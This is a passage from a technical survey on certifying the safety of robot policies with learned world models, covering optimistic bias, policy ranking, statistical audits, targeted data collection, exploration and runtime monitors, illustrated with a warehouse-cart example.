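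The paper's headline gain is GigaWorld-1's 14.9% improvement over the strongest general-purpose video model on an average of six automatic video measures. This average does not measure agreement with real success rates.

### Why video models invent successes

Ma and colleagues compared predicted and real success rates on four robot tasks, including folding boxes and pouring fries. The challenge models they used as baselines often predicted too many successes. Their own model came closer to the real rates, but they still list overly optimistic predictions about failures that depend on contact as a problem for future work.

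Much of this tendency comes from the training data. Developers often train robot models on demonstrations, which usually succeed. Suppose a log contains 1,000 grasps, and the cup rises with the gripper in all of them. As with the expert logs described earlier, a model could fit this log perfectly by learning a shortcut, in this case that closing the gripper always lifts the cup. If a new policy misses the cup on 30% of its attempts, the model would still show the cup rising and predict 100% success instead of 70%.

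Failed attempts teach the model that an action doesn't always have its usual result. If the developer adds 100 grasps that missed, predicting the usual result is wrong on 9% of the training examples, and the model can reduce its error only by using the position of the fingers. The failures have to resemble those of the new policy, because examples of dropped cups teach the model little about cups that tip over.

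A result in the WoVR+ study hints at how much a world model can overstate success. Zhou and colleagues trained a world model on 500 recorded runs of a simulated task, then used it to generate 512 runs from matching starting states. Of the recorded runs, 401 (80%) succeeded, compared with 480 (94%) of the generated runs. They kept only the successes as training examples for a policy and did not present the counts as a test of the model's accuracy. The comparison is fair only if the same policy produced both sets of runs.

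Including some failures in the training data is not enough to remove the optimistic bias. Several challenge models were overconfident even though the data set released for the challenge contained failed policy runs as well as human demonstrations. The experiments by Ma and colleagues do not isolate the effect of failures, because they varied the source of the training videos and not the share that showed failures. A shortage of failures is a plausible explanation for the bias and fits the results, but a verifier should measure the remaining optimism on the new policy instead of assuming that failure data have removed it.

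The new policy's own actions matter for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues also tested their model on actions from an exploring policy, running those actions in a simulator to get the true result. The predicted images were clearly less accurate than those for held-out demonstrations, although the two tests used different clips.

### Ranking policies with a model that is wrong about each

The simulation identity explains how a model can misjudge every policy and still compare them correctly. Ariq and Ahmad apply it to two policies, A and B, and subtract. For harm within H steps, this gives

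true difference − predicted difference = H × [(average of e_A over A's real occupancy) − (average of e_B over B's real occupancy)],

where each difference is A's probability of harm minus B's, and e is again the one-step error weighted by the harm that the model predicts afterwards. If the two averages are equal, the predicted difference is exactly right, however large the averages are.

They turn this into a bound by separating out an error c(s, a) that both policies share. Suppose e_A and e_B never differ from c by more than ε_A and ε_B, and c itself varies by at most R between state-action pairs. Let V be the largest difference between the shares of steps that the two policies spend in any one set of pairs. Then

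|true difference − predicted difference| ≤ H × (ε_A + ε_B + R × V).

If a model understates risk by one to two percentage points at each of 20 steps, give or take 0.1 points for each policy, its prediction for either policy will be roughly 20 to 40 points too low. If the policies' occupancies differ by at most 10%, the error in the predicted difference in risk between the policies is at most 20 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 1 × 0.1), or six points. The mathematics is elementary, as Ariq and Ahmad say, but the bound is hard to use in advance because c and the real occupancies are unknown.

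Their experiment is more informative. They used two standard simulated tasks, making a two-legged "cheetah" run and a "walker" walk. For each task they trained policies with three learning algorithms and three random seeds, and saved five versions from each training run, giving 45 policies. They fitted an ensemble of five models to 500,000 recorded steps, ran each policy 128 times in the model, and compared the results with 50 new runs in the physics simulator, which served as the real environment. Each of these runs lasted 500 steps.

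| Result | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies that the model put in the wrong order | about 2% | about 10% |
| Error in predicted differences, relative to the two policies' separate errors combined (versions from the same training run) | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Average correlation between two policies' errors from the same start | 0.007 | 0.090 |
| Decisions certified with 64 real runs | 13.2% | 0% |

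The first row follows from the reported rank correlations of 0.962 and 0.800. The model ranked policies well on both tasks, although its highest predicted return on the walker task was 136.5 and the highest real return was 171.0. The second row shows how much shared errors canceled, with 1 meaning no cancellation. Errors canceled much more on the walker task, yet the ranking was worse. Ranking accuracy depends on whether the remaining error is small compared with the real differences between policies.

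Ariq and Ahmad expected the model's errors to cancel best when comparing two versions of a policy from the same training run, because they behave alike. This held for the walker, where the model misordered 4.4% of pairs from the same run and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different seeds. For the cheetah, errors canceled slightly less within a run than between runs, so a verifier can't assume that related policies are the easiest to compare.

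### Why the matched audits helped so little

The study's main surprise concerns *audits*, fresh real runs that check the model's predictions. Ariq and Ahmad ran both policies of a pair from the same starting state and measured the model's error for each. If the model errs in the same direction for both, subtracting the errors removes part of the random variation:

variance of the difference = variance of error A + variance of error B − 2 × (covariance of the two errors).

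The covariance was close to zero, so matching changed the standard deviation by less than 3% on either task. Over 500 steps, two policies that start in the same state soon follow different paths, where the model's errors differ. For the walker, the correlation fell from 0.164 for the policies with the most similar occupancies to 0.024 for the least similar. A model's errors can cancel on average over many runs without canceling in each matched pair. Shorter runs might preserve more of the correlation, but the study did not test them.

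The statistical limits were also very wide. Their method, RAVEL, ranks the policies in the model and then uses audits to eliminate a policy only when real data show that another is better. Its intervals must hold for every pair and at every stopping point. If a single measured error can lie anywhere between −B and B, the interval after n audits extends in each direction by

B × √[2 ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n],

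where K is the number of policies, N the maximum number of audits per pair and δ the permitted chance of a mistake. With eight policies, eight audits and δ = 5%, this is about 1.6 × B. The assumption alone already puts the average error between −B and B, so these audits say less than the verifier assumed at the outset. Narrowing the interval to a tenth of B would take about 3,150 audits per pair.

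In the experiment, the intervals contained the true difference more than 99.7% of the time, so they were safe but much wider than necessary. For the walker, RAVEL never certified a choice.

Even so, the model helped to pick a good policy when real runs were scarce. The table shows the loss from picking the wrong walker policy, on the same normalized scale as the study's other comparisons. Successive halving, the alternative, repeatedly drops the policies that do worst in real runs, without using the model.

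| Real runs | RAVEL | Successive halving |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

Before the experiment, Ariq and Ahmad set a target of halving the number of real runs. The method reduced the number by a factor of 1.33 for the walker and not at all for the cheetah, so it missed the target on both tasks.

### When the policy is optimized further

The last part of the study is the closest to the verifier's problem. Ariq and Ahmad optimized ten policies per task for another 500 steps each in the frozen model. Average real return fell by 22.4 for the cheetah and 28.5 for the walker, while predicted return fell by 4.6 and 17.5. The model therefore predicted only part of the decline. This differs from the usual account of model exploitation, in which predicted return rises while real return falls.

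A verifier should still treat this as a warning, because the model's overestimate grew by about 18 and 11 points. An alarm triggered by suspiciously high predicted scores would have missed it. Audits with 16 or 32 real runs detected none of the failures on either task, and audits with 64 detected two-thirds for the cheetah and none for the walker.

One cheetah policy's return in the simulator fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. These returns lie outside the range the study gives for its 45 policies, so they may be on a different scale. If the scale is the same, this policy accounts for nearly all of the average gap that opened on the cheetah task.

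This small preprint covers two simulated tasks, with one fitted ensemble for each, and repeatedly compares the same 45 policies. It shows that a model can rank policies well even when the audits are uninformative. It doesn't show how often that happens with other models, shorter runs or real robots.

The PrimeSim study suggests the opposite. Davies and colleagues optimized one policy for 200 steps inside their model, and its success rate in the LIBERO simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. The model predicted 60.1% before and 71.9% after, so its error stayed below two percentage points. The two studies differ in the kind of model, the tasks, the learning algorithm and the amount of data, and neither shows which difference mattered. For a new policy, a verifier therefore has to measure the gap between predicted and actual success after optimization has finished.

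### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A verifier who has measured the model's error on some real runs can subtract it from the model's prediction. *Prediction-powered inference* is a general name for methods that combine many cheap predictions with a few true outcomes in this way. The simplest estimate is

estimated harm = (harm rate in all simulated runs) + (average of real outcome − simulated outcome in matched runs),

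where an outcome is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. It resembles the doubly robust estimate from logged data, but needs no importance weights because the new policy itself produces the real runs.

Suppose the model simulates the new policy from 10,000 starting states and 22% of the runs end in harm. The verifier also carries out 200 real runs, each matched with a simulated one:

| | Harm in the model | No harm in the model |
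|---|---|---|
| Harm in reality | 34 | 16 |
| No harm in reality | 6 | 144 |

The real harm rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the model's rate on the same starts is 20%. The model's rate is therefore five points too low, and adding five points to its overall rate of 22% gives a corrected estimate of 27%. This is higher than the 25% from the real runs because the 200 starts were slightly easier than average, judging by the model's predictions.

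The correction also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the real runs alone, so the 95% interval shrinks from about ±6.0 to ±4.6 points. Getting the same precision from real runs alone would take about 340 trials.

The gain depends on whether the model predicts harm in the *same* runs. Suppose the overall rates were unchanged but only 10 runs ended in harm in both, as chance would produce. The standard error of the corrected estimate would then be 4.2 points, and the verifier would do better to ignore the model. A *control variate* avoids this loss by giving the model only as much weight as it deserves:

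estimated harm = (real harm rate) + λ × [(model's rate in all runs) − (model's rate in the matched runs)].

The simple correction uses λ = 1. The best λ is the covariance of real and simulated outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated ones. For the table above, this λ is 0.75, which gives an estimate of 26.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the real and simulated outcomes are unrelated, the best λ is zero, and the formula returns the harm rate observed in the real trials.

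With unlimited simulation and the best λ, the number of real trials needed falls by a share equal to the square of the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across individual runs of one policy. A correlation of about 0.71 halves the trials, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces them by 9%. The figures of 0.97 and 0.99 above compare success rates across policies or tasks, so they don't predict this reduction. As Ariq and Ahmad note, the verifier must choose λ from separate data or allow for the uncertainty in estimating it.

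The matched starts must be a random sample of deployment conditions and, as with the doubly robust correction, the real runs must be held out from both the model and the policy. The extra simulated runs require only images of more starting scenes, which are much easier to collect than robot trials.

### Rare harms still need real trials

The saving mostly disappears when harm is rare. Every real harm either occurs in a run where the model also predicts harm or in one where it doesn't, so

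real harm rate ≤ (model's harm rate) + (rate of harms that the model misses).

Only real trials can bound the last term. By the earlier 3/n rule, 300 matched runs with no missed harm give it an upper bound of about 1%. But if those runs contain no harm at all, they give the same bound on the total harm rate without the model.

The warehouse cart is an extreme case because the model predicts no collision on any fast trip. The simulated outcomes never vary, so they can't explain any variation in the real ones. The corrected estimate therefore equals the collision rate in the real trials, however many trips the developer simulates. With 200 real fast trips, about ten would end in a collision. The estimate would then be 5%, with an interval of about ±3 points, which is easily enough to refute the model's prediction of no collisions.

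For a limit of 1% per run, a plan that tolerates one harmful run needs about 470 real runs, instead of 300 for a plan that tolerates none. These numbers hold only if the verifier chooses the plan in advance. A verifier who keeps adding runs until the results look acceptable needs wider confidence limits, like those in RAVEL, that stay valid whenever the verifier stops.

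## Collecting targeted data before deployment

The warehouse log holds ten fast trips, which are too few to show that the collision rate is below 1%, whatever the method of analysis. If the developer still wants to use the fast aisle, more carts have to make real trips down it. These trips take time and may cause harm, so the developer has to choose them carefully.

### What one safety claim costs

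If an aisle's true collision rate is 1%, n trips are all safe with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 fast trips without a collision show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The behavior policy would have to make about 299,000 trips to produce that many fast ones. The optimizer chose the fast aisle because of the good record of the ten trips in the log, so those trips don't count toward the 299.

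| True collision rate | Average number of trips to the first collision | Chance of 299 safe trips in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 in 4.6 million |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 74% |

Rejecting a dangerous aisle takes about 20 trips and one collision. Accepting a safe one takes all 299 trips, and an aisle with half the permitted collision rate still fails 78% of the time. Under the earlier 470-trip plan, which allows one collision, such an aisle fails 68% of the time.

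The trips also have to cover the conditions the carts will meet in deployment. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that physical properties and dynamics can move outside the training data even when the policy does nothing unusual. If the carts make all 299 trips on a dry floor, the 1% limit applies only to dry floors.

### Fitting, optimizing and collecting in a loop

Ross and Bagnell turned a common engineering practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. Each round has three steps:

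1. Fit a model to all the data so far.
2. Optimize a policy in that model.
3. Collect new data in the real system, half by running the current policy and half from a fixed *exploration distribution*, such as the behavior of an expert.

Suppose each round in the warehouse adds 100 trips, half of them exploration trips that use a random aisle. The first policy always takes the fast aisle, so the round contains about 75 trips through that aisle and four collisions. The policy's own data corrects the error that the optimizer had exploited. The refitted model predicts a collision rate of about 5% there, and the next policy avoids the aisle.

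The exploration data correct the opposite error, an overestimate of risk. If the fast aisle's true collision rate is 0.1% but one of the ten logged trips happened to end in a collision, the model predicts 10%. The optimized policy then never enters the aisle, so its own data never correct the estimate. With 25 exploratory fast trips per round, 40 rounds add 1,000 trips and about one more collision, which lowers the estimate to about 0.2%.

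The guarantee compares the optimized policy with any other policy. In a single model, the first policy's extra cost is at most

K × (error under the optimized policy + error under the comparison policy) + planning error.

Each error is the model's average one-step error over that policy's occupancy, and K depends only on the discount factor and the range of costs. Let C be the comparison policy's coverage coefficient relative to the exploration distribution, which is at least 1. Then

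error under the optimized policy + error under the comparison policy
≤ error under the optimized policy + C × error on the exploration data
≤ C × (error under the optimized policy + error on the exploration data)
= 2C × average error on the round's data.

The bound no longer contains the coefficient for the optimized policy, which made the bound for a fixed log so weak. The developer fits each round's model before that round's data arrive, so the last line is a prediction error on fresh data. Ross and Bagnell show that, with a suitable fitting method, the average of this error over the rounds approaches the error of the best single model for all the data. The loop therefore either finds a good policy or shows that no model of the chosen kind fits the data.

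The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence and a mixture that picks one of the policies at random before each run. It covers the last policy only if the occupancies converge over the rounds, although the last policy often did equally well in practice. The guarantee compares a policy with others but doesn't limit its probability of harm. A verifier who wants only that limit needs data from the finished policy. The exploration half of the data matters because it may lead to a better policy that is just as safe.

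Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, averaging over 20 repetitions. For hovering, they added 100 recorded transitions per round. The loop learned to hover well with each of three exploration distributions. Fitting a model to exploration data alone worked with only one of them. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stopped, which they attribute to the lack of exploration.

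The planning error in the bound can be large in complex problems. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* shows that the loop may perform poorly when the planner is far from optimal. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) proposes two related algorithms that need less computation to plan and have tighter performance bounds.

### Where to explore

The loop does not specify which exploration distribution to use. Suppose a warehouse has the following record, and the specification requires a collision rate below 1% in every aisle the new policy uses.

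| Aisle | Trips so far | Collisions | Share of the new policy's trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 30% |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20,000 | 0 | 70% |

One rule is to collect data from every state that any policy could reach. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) does this for environments with finitely many states. For each state and time step, its algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being there and zero otherwise, and learns policies that earn it. It then collects data by running these policies and taking random actions in the target state. The paper calls a state *significant* if some policy reaches it with at least a chosen probability. For any policy, the probability of reaching a significant state and taking a given action there is at most 2SAH times the probability of that state and action in the data, where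 S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. This limits the coverage coefficient for every future policy, except at states that every policy almost never reaches.

The number of runs needed for such broad coverage grows roughly with H⁵S²A/ε², where ε is the permitted loss from choosing an imperfect policy. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the S². With a reward known in advance, the number of runs grows only with S, so in a warehouse with 1,000 states, preparing for every possible reward can take about 1,000 times as many runs. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a simpler method that reduces the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. A specification that lists N kinds of harm requires coverage for only N rewards. An algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles N given rewards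 with a number of runs that grows with the logarithm of N.

In the example, this rule sends carts through aisles B and C many times, although the new policy uses neither. These extra runs are worthwhile if the developer expects to verify many different policies. For one finished policy they are mostly wasted, because the number of runs needed to bound its harm rate does not depend on the number of states. The rule is also dangerous on real equipment, because it repeatedly steers the equipment toward all reachable states, including harmful ones.

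A second rule is to go where the model is most uncertain. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes several systems of this kind, including Plan2Explore, which trains an exploration policy inside a world model and uses disagreement within an ensemble as its guide. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, put the idea on a firmer footing with an algorithm called OPAX. It looks for the policy with the highest total of

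ln(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance),

summed over all steps and state variables. Half this total is an upper limit on how much the run can teach about the dynamics. Dividing by the noise variance steers the search away from places that are merely random. If the epistemic variance is 1, the score is 0.69 with a noise variance of 1 and only 0.01 with a noise variance of 100. Because the true dynamics are unknown, OPAX plans with whichever plausible dynamics promise the most information.

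Sukhija and colleagues prove that for a broad class of smooth systems, the model's uncertainty falls to zero everywhere the policies can reach. The proof requires *calibration*, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's error range at every state-action pair. In simulated tasks, models trained on OPAX data were much better for planning toward new goals than models from an algorithm that explored for only one task, and equally good on the tasks that algorithm had trained for. Simpler planners that also sought uncertainty did nearly as well as OPAX, so most of the benefit seems to come from seeking uncertainty rather than from OPAX's more complex planner.

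With a calibrated model, this rule would direct more trips to aisles B and C, where the estimates are least certain. But aisle B's five collisions in ten trips are already enough to reject it, since the chance of that result would be less than one in 40 million if its true collision rate were below 1%. With an uncalibrated ensemble, the rule can also miss places like the cart's fast aisle, where all the models predict the same wrong rate.

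When the developer knows the form of the dynamics and is missing only a few parameters, they can measure those parameters directly. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) trains an exploration policy in a simulator to make movements whose outcomes depend strongly on the unknown parameters, such as mass or friction. The developer then runs this policy on the real robot, uses the data to fit the parameters, and trains the task policy in the corrected simulator. One real run was typically enough in the paper's four tasks, which included balancing a rod and playing shuffleboard. An inaccurate simulator can still produce a good exploration policy, because measuring a parameter can require less precision than performing the task. For example, hitting a ball to a precise spot requires knowing its mass, but almost any contact is enough to measure that mass.

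The quantity they use is the *Fisher information*. For a model that predicts the next state as f_θ(s, a) plus noise of variance σ², it is

I = (1/σ²) × average of Σ (∇f_θ)(∇f_θ)ᵀ, summed over the steps of a run,

where ∇f_θ is the rate at which the prediction changes with the parameters. The total squared error of any unbiased estimate from T runs is at least the trace of I⁻¹ divided by T, and the exploration policy minimizes this trace.

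Some trials give much more information than others. Suppose a cart's braking distance is c × v², where v is its speed and c is unknown. If measurement noise is the same at every speed, the information one stop gives about c grows with v⁴, because the predicted distance changes with c at the rate v². One stop from 1 meter per second then gives as much information about c as 16 stops from 0.5 meters per second. But if the formula is wrong, the developer gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Choosing trials by how much information they give also treats errors in all unknown parameters alike, so it wastes trials on parameters that don't affect harm unless the developer leaves them out.

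The developer can rank possible trials by how likely each is to change a particular verdict. In the example, aisle A needs 99 more safe trips to reach 299. Aisle D already has far more than enough, and results from B and C can't change whether the policy passes. All the trips therefore go to aisle A, and the test ends at the first collision.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier coverage map, in which uncovered aisles received 0.1% of the new policy's trips but added 2.0 percentage points to the harm bound. If those trips all use one aisle, about 700 deliberate trips there, all safe, would cut the 2.0 points to 0.02. Running the new policy for 700 trips would send a cart there less than once on average. Barring the policy from that aisle would remove the 2.0 points without any trips, so the developer should consider changing the policy before collecting data.

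This rule makes poor use of trials if the policy or the specification later changes, because the data provide little information about anything else. It also assigns no trials to hazards that nobody has listed.

### Evidence from robots

Robot studies have begun to compare kinds of training data for world models. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. One AI model proposed a task based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward, and a second tried to carry it out. Small changes in a task's wording changed the robot's behavior, producing missed grasps, slips and collisions as well as successes.

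The researchers trained video world models on this data and on data from people controlling the robot remotely. They tested the models on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The table gives the difference between predicted and real images for five kinds of clip, on a standard scale where lower is better.

| Clip shows | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
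|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Replacing demonstrations with an equal number of hours of robot play cut the prediction error by 2% on successes and by 8% to 18% on the other clips. Using five times as much robot play cut the error by a further 13% on successes but only 3% on missed grasps, and did not help on collisions. The kind of data therefore mattered more than the amount for predicting missed grasps and collisions. Reordering the training data to gradually introduce unusual interactions lowered the collision error to 0.072.

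When Yin and colleagues used the models to predict the success rates of 18 policies, the model trained on human play did worst. They suggest that human play, though varied, didn't match what policies do. The model trained on robot play gave predictions that followed the real rates fairly closely (a correlation of 0.88), and optimizing a policy inside it raised real success by up to 65%. The same procedure in the model trained on demonstrations sometimes lowered real success, because the policy exploited failures that the model didn't recognize. Yin and colleagues note that their collection method produces many redundant runs, and they suggest favoring uncertain or rare interactions in future.

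A developer who collects data with a trained policy also has to choose which version of it to run. As the first section noted, *Beyond Validation Loss* found that episodes from an early, more varied version of a policy made a better world model than episodes from the final version. Its other results suggest why. As training went on, the robot policies' success rate on a single attempt kept rising or leveled off, but their chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts from the same starting position peaked earlier and then fell. The policies were becoming more reliable from easy positions and losing their occasional successes from hard ones.

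The average success rate can rise while the chance of at least one success in eight attempts falls. In an invented example with two starting positions, an early version succeeds half the time from each, so its average is 50% and it succeeds at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. A later version always succeeds from one position but succeeds only 10% of the time from the other. Its average is 55%, but its chance of at least one success in eight attempts, averaged over the two positions, is only 78%.

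The study collected equal numbers of runs from an earlier and a final version of a policy, kept the successful ones, and trained a new policy on each set together with the original data. On a simulated threading task, the new policy succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts with data from the earlier version and 32.1% with data from the final one. On a task of putting away a mug, it succeeded in 55.8% and 50.2%, respectively. These results concern training policies, so they support the world-model finding only indirectly. Varied earlier versions are a good source of data for fitting a world model, but the runs for its final test can only come from the final version.

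In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested repeated data collection and model refitting on a real robot arm. They trained a video model on roughly 50 successes and 50 failures per task, choosing failures that came close to succeeding. They optimized a policy in the model, ran it on the robot, added the new runs to the data, refitted the model, and optimized again, starting from the original policy.

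| Real success rate | Place a cup on a plate | Push a cube into a dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After one round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After two rounds | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The first two rows come from 30 real runs per task. If the third does too, the combined successes rose from 12 of 60 to 23 and then to 31. The overall gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the gain in the second round alone could be due to chance.

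After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, which the model wrongly rewarded. Data from that policy helped correct the error in the next model, as in the warehouse, but the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of simply having more data. In a different comparison, on one real task, the model's predicted outcomes matched the true ones in 90% of test cases when the near misses were included and 54% when they were left out.

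### Collecting the data safely

Every precaution that makes a trial safer also changes what the trial tests, so the developer has to work out which part of the safety claim the data still support.

Driving slowly reduces both the chance and the force of a collision. But slow and fast trips are different state-action pairs, so the collision rate measured on slow trips does not apply to fast ones. Suppose a cart needs 0.4 meters to stop at half speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the cart needs 1.6 meters at full speed. If a person steps out one meter ahead, it can stop in time only at the lower speed. Hundreds of safe slow trips could include many such encounters without revealing the danger at full speed.

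Replacing people with foam dummies makes collisions harmless and can also reduce the number of trips needed. If someone is in the aisle on only 1% of ordinary trips, 299 safe trips past a dummy limit the collision rate when someone is there to 1%, and so limit the overall rate to 0.01%. Establishing the same overall limit with ordinary trips would take about 30,000 of them, all safe. The calculation assumes that the developer knows how often people are in the aisle and that people behave like the dummies, which don't step backward or reach for a box.

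Physical barriers and limits on movement can help a robot collect data safely without supervision. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robots that collected data at a bin with tilted edges, which kept objects from falling out. The robots could not move outside the bin. Yin and colleagues limited their robot's joints and workspace and had it retrieve objects that drifted toward the edge. Data from such a setup contain few or no examples of what happens outside the limits, so a model fitted to these data can support claims about a deployed robot only if the same limits remain in place.

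A human supervisor can stop a run before harm occurs, but nobody knows how that run would have ended. If the supervisor stops 15 of 299 trips and the others are safe, the cautious choice is to count all 15 as collisions. The 95% upper limit on the collision rate is then about 8%, compared with 1% if the stopped trips count as safe. The lower figure applies only to the cart and supervisor together, and only if an equally attentive supervisor remains during deployment.

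A trusted simulator is the natural place for reward-free exploration, or for a first search that rules out bad policies before any real trial, because mistakes there cause no real harm. Real trials still have to cover whatever the simulator leaves out.

The developer can also widen the set of permitted actions gradually. Suppose the earlier limits hold, with a collision rate of at most 0.1% at 1 meter per second and a rise of at most two percentage points per additional 0.1 meters per second. A developer who accepts a 1% risk per test trip can then try 1.045 meters per second. About 3,000 trips without a collision at that speed bring its limit down to 0.1%, allowing another step of the same size. Reaching 1.5 meters per second takes 12 steps and about 36,000 trips, or more if all the limits have to hold together. Going straight to 1.5 would take only 3,000 trips for the same final limit,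 but as far as the developer knows, the risk on each could be as high as 10.1%. Small steps can still be far more dangerous than calculated if carts start to skid above a certain speed.

### Each refit produces another new policy

When the new data arrive, the developer refits the model and optimizes again, which produces another new policy. This policy may use aisles that the last one avoided, so the verifier has to redraw the coverage map and repeat the audits.

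The developer needs three separate sets of trips, one to fit the model, one to help choose among the policies from different rounds, and one, used for neither, to test the final choice. If a policy fails its final test, the developer can add those trips to the training data, where they are especially useful, but then needs new trips to test the next policy.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad policy will pass. Suppose each of ten rounds produces a policy with a true collision rate of 1%, and each policy must complete 299 new trips without a collision to pass. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% over ten rounds, the developer can allow 0.5% per round, which raises the required number of collision-free trips from 299 to 528. Using small, separate checks during the loop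 and saving the full test for one frozen policy at the end usually takes fewer trips.

Before the first round, the developer should set the conditions for ending the loop. It can end in success when further rounds barely change the policy, the policy rarely leaves the known region, and it then passes the final test. It should end in failure if the model's error on the combined data stays high, because Ross and Bagnell's result then suggests that the kind of model is inadequate, which more rounds won't fix. It should also end when the limit on trials or collisions is reached. The developer can then fall back on the policy that always takes the slow aisle, which already passed in the pessimistic model.

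## Stating the certificate and monitoring its conditions

Suppose the verifier simulates the finished policy in the pessimistic model, where leaving the known region counts as failure. The policy causes harm inside the region in 0.1% of runs and leaves the region in another 0.2%. Each run lasts 30 steps, and the data limit the model's error inside the region to 0.01% per step. The known-region proof then gives

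probability of harm or exit ≤ 0.1% + 0.2% + 30 × 0.01% = 0.6%.

The 0.01% comes from a finite set of records, which may by chance contain unusually few errors. If the verifier derived it with 95% confidence, the method produces too low a limit for at most one data set in 20. This 5% applies to the evidence and the 0.6% applies to runs of the policy, so the certificate should give both numbers. Their sum, 5.6%, is a valid overall figure, but it doesn't show that the verifier could reduce the larger part with relatively little extra data. If the known region consists of 50 aisles, showing an error limit of 0.01% for all of them at 95% confidence takes about 69,000 collision-free trips per aisle. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 57% more trips.

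The bound applies to a single run. Over 1,000 independent runs, it allows an average of about six to end in harm or an exit, and a chance of up to 99.8% that at least one does. A certificate for a fleet of carts therefore has to state how many runs it covers.

### What the certificate has to name

For the example, the statement could read:

> If policy version 14 runs with monitor version 3 and starts in the listed conditions, and no next-step probability from world model version 7 is off by more than 0.01% in region K, the policy has at most a 0.6% chance of causing harm or leaving K within 30 steps. The listed data establish the 0.01% error limit with 95% confidence under the listed assumptions.

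Changing any named item voids the certificate, but the amount of work needed for a new one varies.

| Item | What to record | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Exact version | New error limits and a new simulation |
| Policy | Exact version, how it randomizes, and any software that alters its actions | A new simulation |
| Known region | The list of state-action pairs, or the detector and its threshold | New error limits and a new simulation |
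| Specification | Which events count as harm | A new simulation, and new error limits if the old ones covered only the old harms |
| Starting conditions and horizon | Where runs begin and how long they last | A new simulation |
| Data and method | The records used, the statistical procedure, and how many policies the verifier tested | New error limits |
| Assumptions | Complete state, no hidden confounding, independent records, unchanged environment | New data if an assumption fails |
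| Safeguards | Speed limits, supervisors, monitor and fallback | A new simulation, and new data if the old data depended on the safeguard |

If the error limit holds for every known state-action pair at once, a new policy needs only a new simulation. It needs its own real trials if the limit came from real trials of the old policy.

Resurfacing the floor may void the certificate even if no software has changed. The version numbers won't reflect this, so someone has to check the certificate's assumptions while the system is running.

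### The monitor and the fallback

Before each action, a *runtime monitor* checks whether the state and the proposed action lie in the known region. If they don't, a *fallback* policy acts instead, for example by stopping the cart. The bound counts every exit from the region as harm, so preventing exits lowers it. The verifier must simulate the policy, monitor and fallback together, since the fallback may lead to states that the policy alone would never visit.

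The monitor can also compare outcomes with the model's predictions. This works poorly if the only signal is the harm itself. If the collision rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% per step, the first collision comes after 1,000 steps on average, and the monitor can't detect the change before then. Braking distance is a better signal because a slippery floor changes it at every stop.

Checking one action at a time isn't enough either, because a familiar action can lead to a place that the system can leave only through unfamiliar states. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes the black-box simplex architecture, which deals with this problem. An advanced controller acts only as long as a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety. Verification then has to cover only a few steps ahead, because the backup takes over before the system leaves the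 recoverable states. However, someone must first determine which states are recoverable.

### Staying among familiar states

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, compute such a set from logged data. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. A Lyapunov density model applies the idea to staying near the data. If P(s, a) is the density of the training data at a state-action pair, the function is

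G(s₀, a₀) = minimum over later actions of [maximum over steps t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)].

The quantity −log P is large where data are sparse. G therefore measures the sparsest data the system must pass through if it takes action a₀ and then stays as close to familiar pairs as it can. If G is at most −log c, some sequence of actions keeps the density at c or above forever.

Suppose a cart at a junction can turn into a one-way passage or stay in the main aisle. The next pairs in the passage have densities of 5%, 4% and 0.001%, while those in the main aisle each have 2%. With a threshold of 1%, a monitor that checks only the current density permits both options and ranks the passage higher. G corresponds to a density of 0.001% for the passage and 2% for the aisle, so a monitor that uses G permits only the aisle.

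Planning further ahead would let a plain density check detect the problem in this passage, but not in a longer one. Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon, there is a data set for which the plain check leads the system into a region with almost no data, even if the planner has the exact dynamics and density.

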